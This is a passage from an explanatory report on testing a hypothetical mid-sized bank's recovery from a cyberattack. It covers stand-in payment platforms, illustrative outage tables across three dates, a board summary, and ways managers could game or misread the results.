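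Isolation matters because the intruder may still be on the main network when the rebuilding starts. Fernley would keep verified copies of its payments software in the isolated environment, along with backups that nobody can alter. Its own engineers could reinstall the software without waiting for the supplier, but they would have to practise the installation beforehand.

A stand-in platform lets customers pay again sooner after an outage. Monzo has one that runs on Google's cloud, while its main platform runs on Amazon's. The two use separately written software, so one bug is less likely to stop both. The stand-in handles card payments, cash withdrawals, bank transfers and balances. It logs what it approves, and the main platform uses the log to update its own records when it recovers. Monzo puts the stand-in's running cost at about 1% of the main platform's, whereas duplicating everything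 might double its total platform costs. In August 2024 it turned on the whole stand-in for all customers during an outage of about an hour. A small number of customers use the stand-in all the time, so the bank knows that it works.

Monzo accepts some limits in its stand-in, which holds a slightly delayed copy of customers' balances and so could approve a payment that someone can't afford. Lawson (2025), writing for Monzo, adds that the system immediately declines payments to gambling merchants and leaves out some niche products. Lawson warns that the design might not suit everyone, and considers it most cost-effective at large scale and most applicable where a bank controls the software at both ends.

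Fernley is a harder case because it is only a mid-sized bank and buys its payments software. A stand-in from the same supplier might have the same flaws, while one from a new supplier would probably cost much more than 1%.

Continuous copying also means that if an intruder has quietly changed payees' account numbers on the main platform, the stand-in will receive the changes. Fernley could have its stand-in pay only accounts whose details have not changed for 30 days. That would block some genuine payments, but most customers could still buy food and pay their usual bills.

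### The same attack on three different dates

The next table compares Fernley's recovery times on the three dates, assuming that it completes its planned work on schedule.

| Step, in hours (illustrative) | Now | In six months | In 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out what happened | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Rebuild the login system | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Wait for the supplier, if the attack spreads fast | 24 | 8 | 0 |
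| Rebuild the payments software | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Deal with a faulty patch | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Restore records | 6, or 40 without nightly backups | 6 | 6 |
| Resolve doubtful data | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Run final checks | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Reconnect | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The steps follow one another, except that the wait for the supplier begins at hour 2 and overlaps with the first two.

In six months, Fernley will have separated its backups from the main network, so even the large shock can't destroy them. A new contract will require the supplier to keep six recovery teams instead of three, which helps all 12 clients rather than moving Fernley ahead of another bank in the queue. Fernley will also have tools for reconciling records and testing patches. The *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* from FS-ISAC, a group through which financial firms share information about threats, recommends automated tests for every software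 change and joining suppliers' programmes for early access to fixes.

The new login system takes nine months, so it will be ready only for the last date. By then Fernley will also have its isolated recovery environment and a stand-in.

UK authorities will tighten the deadlines for reporting incidents from March 2027, according to CIR Magazine's *Incoming FCA rules prompt call to test cyber response*. Fernley should therefore add a person to the runs with later dates whose only job is to report to regulators, and see whether the recovery team has time to answer that person's questions.

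All the results below include the faulty patch and doubtful data. In each pair, the first figure is for slow spread and the second for fast spread.

| Outage in hours (illustrative) | Now | In six months | In 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shock | 54 / 74 | 42 / 46 | 38 / 38 |
| Medium shock | 66 / 74 | 54 / 54 | 42 / 42 |
| Large shock | 100 / 108 | 54 / 54 | 42 / 42 |

Fernley's board can ask what would happen if the shock came on each date and what would improve the result. A medium or large shock in six months would still breach the limit because of the old login system. If Fernley replaced that system in six months instead of nine, those outages would fall from 54 hours to 46, and all six results for that date would be within the limit. The board can decide whether finishing three months earlier is worth the price without agreeing on when the shock will come.

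The attack is the same in every column, so the differences come only from Fernley's work. Attackers will probably improve over 18 months, and the team can allow for that by reading further down the table or by making the attack worse. If, in 18 months, an intruder returned after the rebuild and destroyed the logins and payments software again, Fernley would lose another ten hours, extending the 42-hour outages to 52 hours.

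### The page for the board

UK authorities published good practice on cyber recovery in October 2025 and suggested that boards discuss how sure they are of staying within tolerance, whether their scenarios are severe enough, and whether they have a clear plan for rebuilding (Financial Institutions News' *Regulators publish guidance on cyber response and recovery* (2025)). Fernley's page covers all three topics with one table, two requests and a note on the evidence.

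| Day zero (all figures illustrative) | Outage, against a limit of 48 hours | Time with no service at all | Smallest attack found that breaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 54 to 108 hours | 54 to 108 hours | Small, with nine banks ahead in the supplier's queue |
| In six months | 42 to 54 hours | 42 to 54 hours | Medium, with doubtful data |
| In 18 months | 38 to 42 hours | About 2 hours | Medium, with doubtful data and an intruder who returns after the rebuild |

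The managers ask the board to:

- pay for the new login system to be ready in six months instead of nine
- make £20 million available now for emergency loans, because no preparation will be finished if the attack comes this month

According to the note on evidence, five of the nine current recovery times come from Fernley's own tests, two from the supplier's promises and two from guesses about doubtful data and reconnection. The improvements in the later columns are all targets until someone tests them.

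### Gaming and misreading the result

The easiest way for Fernley to improve the result is to raise the limit from 48 hours to 54, which would turn all four failures in the six-month column into passes without shortening anyone's wait for their wages. Fernley should set the limit before the exercise and require anyone who wants to change it to explain why customers can now wait longer.

Managers can also mistakenly count planned work as finished. If the supplier hires its three extra teams a month late, a small, fast-spreading shock in six months would cause a 62-hour outage instead of a 46-hour one. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, from Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, advises institutions to monitor how well suppliers cope with the demand for faster repairs. As a test, Fernley could ask the supplier to get all six teams working at once on an ordinary afternoon.

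It is harder to spot when recovery times have been chosen to make the bank look good. Suppose engineers rehearsed rebuilding the login system five times and took 9, 10, 12, 14 and 19 hours. The exercise uses the middle result. If it used the slowest, the outage today from a medium shock with slow spread and no complications would last 53 hours instead of 46. The board should see the whole range, particularly if the 19-hour rehearsal was held at night.

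Each of the supplier's 12 clients may expect to be served first, but with three recovery teams, nine would have to wait. One bank's exercise won't reveal this problem if the bank chooses its own place in the queue. The supplier should assign the places, or the facilitator should draw them at random.

With the stand-in, Fernley may also be tempted to overstate its recovery. In 18 months it could report that service returned after two hours, even though customers could make only basic payments and the main system was down for up to 42 hours. The board's page therefore shows the two measures separately.

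Directors may also mistake the counts for odds. Two of the six results for the six-month date are within the limit, but this does not mean that Fernley has a one-in-three chance of coping, because the team chose those six cases to see what would fail and nobody knows how likely each one is.

Fernley may still be unsafe at 18 months. If every step took 15% longer than planned, the 42-hour outages would last just over 48 hours and breach the limit again.
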